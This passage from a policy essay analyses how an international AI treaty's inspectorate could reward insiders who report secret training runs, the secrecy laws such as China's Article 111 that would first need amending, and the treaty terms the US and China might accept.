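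Chinese law distinguishes less between an inspectorate and a rival government. Article 111 of the Criminal Law punishes anyone who illegally provides state secrets or intelligence to institutions, organizations or people outside the country. The usual sentence is five to ten years, but it can be life in especially serious cases, and another article allows the death penalty if the harm is particularly grave. In 2023 China broadened its Counter-Espionage Law to cover other documents and data related to national security and interests. A separate offense covers giving trade secrets to foreign organizations.

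Unless China changed these laws, the engineer could face the same charge whether she reported to the inspectorate or the CIA. Even a data center's address might be ruled a secret, because Chinese secrecy authorities decide disputed cases. A treaty that created an inspectorate reward but left Article 111 unchanged would encourage her to commit a serious crime.

### The immunity a treaty would have to create

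Each government would need to pass a law that made a report to the inspectorate an authorized disclosure, even if it contained classified facts or trade secrets. The law would also have to protect insiders for what they did to make the report, such as copying a chip's serial number, and for accepting the reward, which prosecutors might otherwise call a bribe. It should protect insiders who make honest mistakes, but not those who hand over model weights or sell the same information to a rival.

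Article X of the MIRI draft would partly protect insiders. The version on the If Anyone Builds It website bans "civil or criminal actions" against people who report violations, but it overrides only contracts that would silence them and does not mention secrecy laws. States would have to work out how to reconcile the ban on prosecution with the Espionage Act or Article 111. American courts do not enforce every treaty promise automatically, so Congress would probably have to pass a law.

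The article also protects people who report to any member state. If the United States honored that rule, it could not punish an American with a security clearance who, in good faith, gave the Chinese government evidence of a violation. It is hard to imagine the Senate approving this or China accepting the reverse. Protection limited to reports made to the inspectorate would cover fewer people, but governments would be more likely to honor it.

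A government that was complying with the treaty could easily keep a promise not to prosecute insiders for revealing secrets, because it would lose little by forgiving a mistaken report. A government that was hiding a training run would already have broken a more important promise, and it could get around this one by charging an engineer who reported the run with tax evasion. If China brought a state secrets charge instead, outsiders might never see the evidence, because its courts hear such cases behind closed doors.

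The treaty could make such a prosecution harder to hide. If someone who had reported a violation was arrested on any charge, the treaty could require the government to let the inspectorate meet the person in private within a few days, and could treat refusal as a separate violation. The inspectorate would have to ask for the engineer by name, which could reveal her report to a government that might have arrested her for some other reason. She should therefore decide in advance whether she wants the inspectorate to ask.

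Both countries have accepted a weaker obligation by joining the UN Convention against Corruption, which asks states to consider protecting people who report corruption in good faith to the competent authorities. This shows that neither rejects whistleblower protection in principle. But the convention leaves the decision to each state, and governments can generally meet the obligation through domestic offices.

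The United States did join the Chemical Weapons Convention, but its 1998 law implementing the treaty lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Congress and China would probably both want a similar exception to an AI treaty. If the exception covered reports from military laboratories, insiders there would be no safer than before.

### When a reward becomes spying

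Baker and colleagues suggest that political and industry leaders could publicly affirm that whistleblowers are legitimate, but warn against giving an international agency authority to spy. An inspectorate that paid insiders could resemble either a whistleblower program or a spy agency, depending on how it used the money.

A public reward for voluntary reports is a form of whistleblower program. The state would know how much the inspectorate paid, what kinds of information it paid for and the rules for claiming. The inspectorate would start to resemble an intelligence service if it approached a particular engineer in secret, paid her a monthly fee or asked her to stay at the site and find out more. Whether inspectors were directing her would matter more than the money.

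This line would sometimes be inconvenient. If the engineer reported a building but forgot to say which entrance led to the chips, an inspector would want to ask her. States could allow questions about what she already knew and forbid requests to collect anything new. The agreed list of questions that Baker and colleagues propose could include this rule.

A national bounty would more often amount to spying because its sponsor could change the terms after the engineer made contact, and her government would have no neutral body to complain to. A government could make its bounty somewhat more like a whistleblower program by publishing fixed terms and sending every report to the inspectorate. Baker and colleagues also mention a national verification office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. A Swiss interviewer might reassure the engineer, but China would still notice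 that the United States was paying the interviewer.

### How governments might view each reward

The table gives likely positions inferred from the test-ban talks, existing laws and each country's interests, because none of these governments has stated a view on the three rewards.

| | National bounty | Inspectorate reward | Own-citizen reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Would want to keep the option of recruiting abroad but would prosecute Americans who took a rival's money | Might accept it for commercial sites; would resist it for classified ones | Might accept it, with a domestic office receiving reports first |
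| China | Would condemn it and punish people who responded | Might accept it if China helped write the rules and limit the questions | Might accept it, with its own authorities receiving reports first |
| States with weak intelligence services | Might welcome the findings but worry about selective use | Would probably prefer it | Would probably accept it, though it would tell them little if a large state controlled the reports |

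The United States would want to use any information it could obtain, as it did in Geneva, and it has more money and a larger intelligence service than almost any rival. But it also has many of the most valuable AI secrets, so it might lose more than China if both countries offered bounties. American AI companies would probably tell the Senate this.

In views it sent to the UN in 2025, China said that the verification of nuclear disarmament must be tied to a specific treaty, and that expert work on it should be balanced, nondiscriminatory and based on consensus. An inspectorate reward could meet those conditions more easily than an American bounty could. But in the test-ban talks China tried to make inspections hard to approve, and rewards, unlike monitoring stations, would encourage Chinese citizens to report on their government. China might therefore accept international sensors but reject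 international rewards.

China might agree to more if it received something in return. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how buyers use AI chips could replace some of the broad American restrictions on chip sales. Access to better chips would give China a strong reason to let inspectors talk to its data center staff. It is unclear whether it would be enough for China to amend Article 111.

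Paying citizens for information would be familiar to both the US and Chinese governments. The SEC pays people who report companies for securities violations, and under rules issued in 2022 China's Ministry of State Security can pay more than 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) for an important report of a threat to national security, such as spying. These payments serve the government, however, while a reward for reporting its treaty violations would expose it. Khrushchev's apparent interest in Szilard's version of such a reward is weak evidence that a present-day leader would agree to one. If reports had to pass through a domestic office first, a cheating government would learn who had reported it.

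The response of states with weak intelligence services is harder to predict because their interests differ. Baker and colleagues expect that some could rely on the United States and China to watch each other. In the test-ban talks, many developing countries worried that a few powerful states would selectively use information they had collected themselves, but most wanted to limit such information rather than ban it. Several were more willing to accept it if international data could confirm it. They might take the same view of tips bought by a national bounty. A country that hosted large data centers for foreign companies would have more to protect and might be less enthusiastic about any reward.

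The United States and China do not appear to have discussed any of this, since public accounts of their AI dialogue mention no inspections or protection for insiders. They could begin with something like the test-ban treaty's rule on explanations. Either government could ask about a suspicious data center through the AI incident channel they have agreed to open, and the other would promise to answer within 48 hours. Neither would have to reveal its source or accept that the other was entitled to have one. Once a treaty limited training, however, a violator could take a question as a warning and move its chips, so this would work better as an early step than as a substitute for inspections.

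### Terms that could win consent

At a minimum, the inspectorate would have to offer the same rewards to insiders in California and Shenzhen, and members could not exempt their own companies. The test-ban treaty provides a model, since it gives members an equal right to verify and an equal duty to accept verification. A flat $5 million would still mean more to a Chinese technician than to an American researcher, so the inspectorate could instead offer 20 times the usual annual pay for the person's type of job. A technician whose job usually paid $40,000 would receive $800,000, and a researcher whose job usually paid $1 million would receive $20 million. States might find that fairer, or they might object to the cost.

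Limiting what insiders may disclose would address states' fear of losing secrets. The treaty could list what an insider may report, such as a site's location, how many chips it has and their serial numbers, and the dates and approximate size of a training run. Everything else would remain subject to national secrecy laws. Article IV of the test-ban treaty offers a precedent, because it lets states protect confidential information that is not related to the treaty. Under a similar rule, a government would have difficulty arguing that the location of a prohibited data center was unrelated to an AI treaty.

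States would also be more likely to consent if the inspectorate paid the main reward only after an inspection or a refusal to allow one, because the accused government would have a chance to show the report was wrong. Under the test-ban treaty, a government may have to pay for an inspection if the council finds its request frivolous or abusive. An AI treaty could use the same penalty to deter governments from planting false reports.

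The Australian compromise of 1996 could help with the vote on inspections. If chip records or satellite images supported the engineer's report, the inspection would go ahead unless the council voted to stop it. If the inspectorate had only her word, the council would have to approve the visit. China might accept this because a human source alone would not be enough to open a site to inspectors. The United States might accept it because a few hesitant members could not block a well-supported request. The compromise would not work under the paper version of the MIRI draft, where either country can block any decision.

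States would find it hardest to agree on whether governments could keep offering their own bounties. A complete ban would be impossible to verify because intelligence services could keep paying people in secret, and the United States would be unlikely to promise that the CIA would stop. A ban on advertised bounties would be much easier to check because advertisements have to be visible to reach insiders. If the United States refused even that, the treaty could cap national rewards below the inspectorate's and require governments to pass on every report they bought. Governments could secretly break both rules, but they could no longer openly outbid the inspectorate.

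The most plausible agreement would therefore ban public offers but not mention secret recruitment, an omission also found in the 1972 agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. The engineer could lawfully claim one reward, from the inspectorate. The CIA could still approach her privately, and China could arrest her if she accepted.
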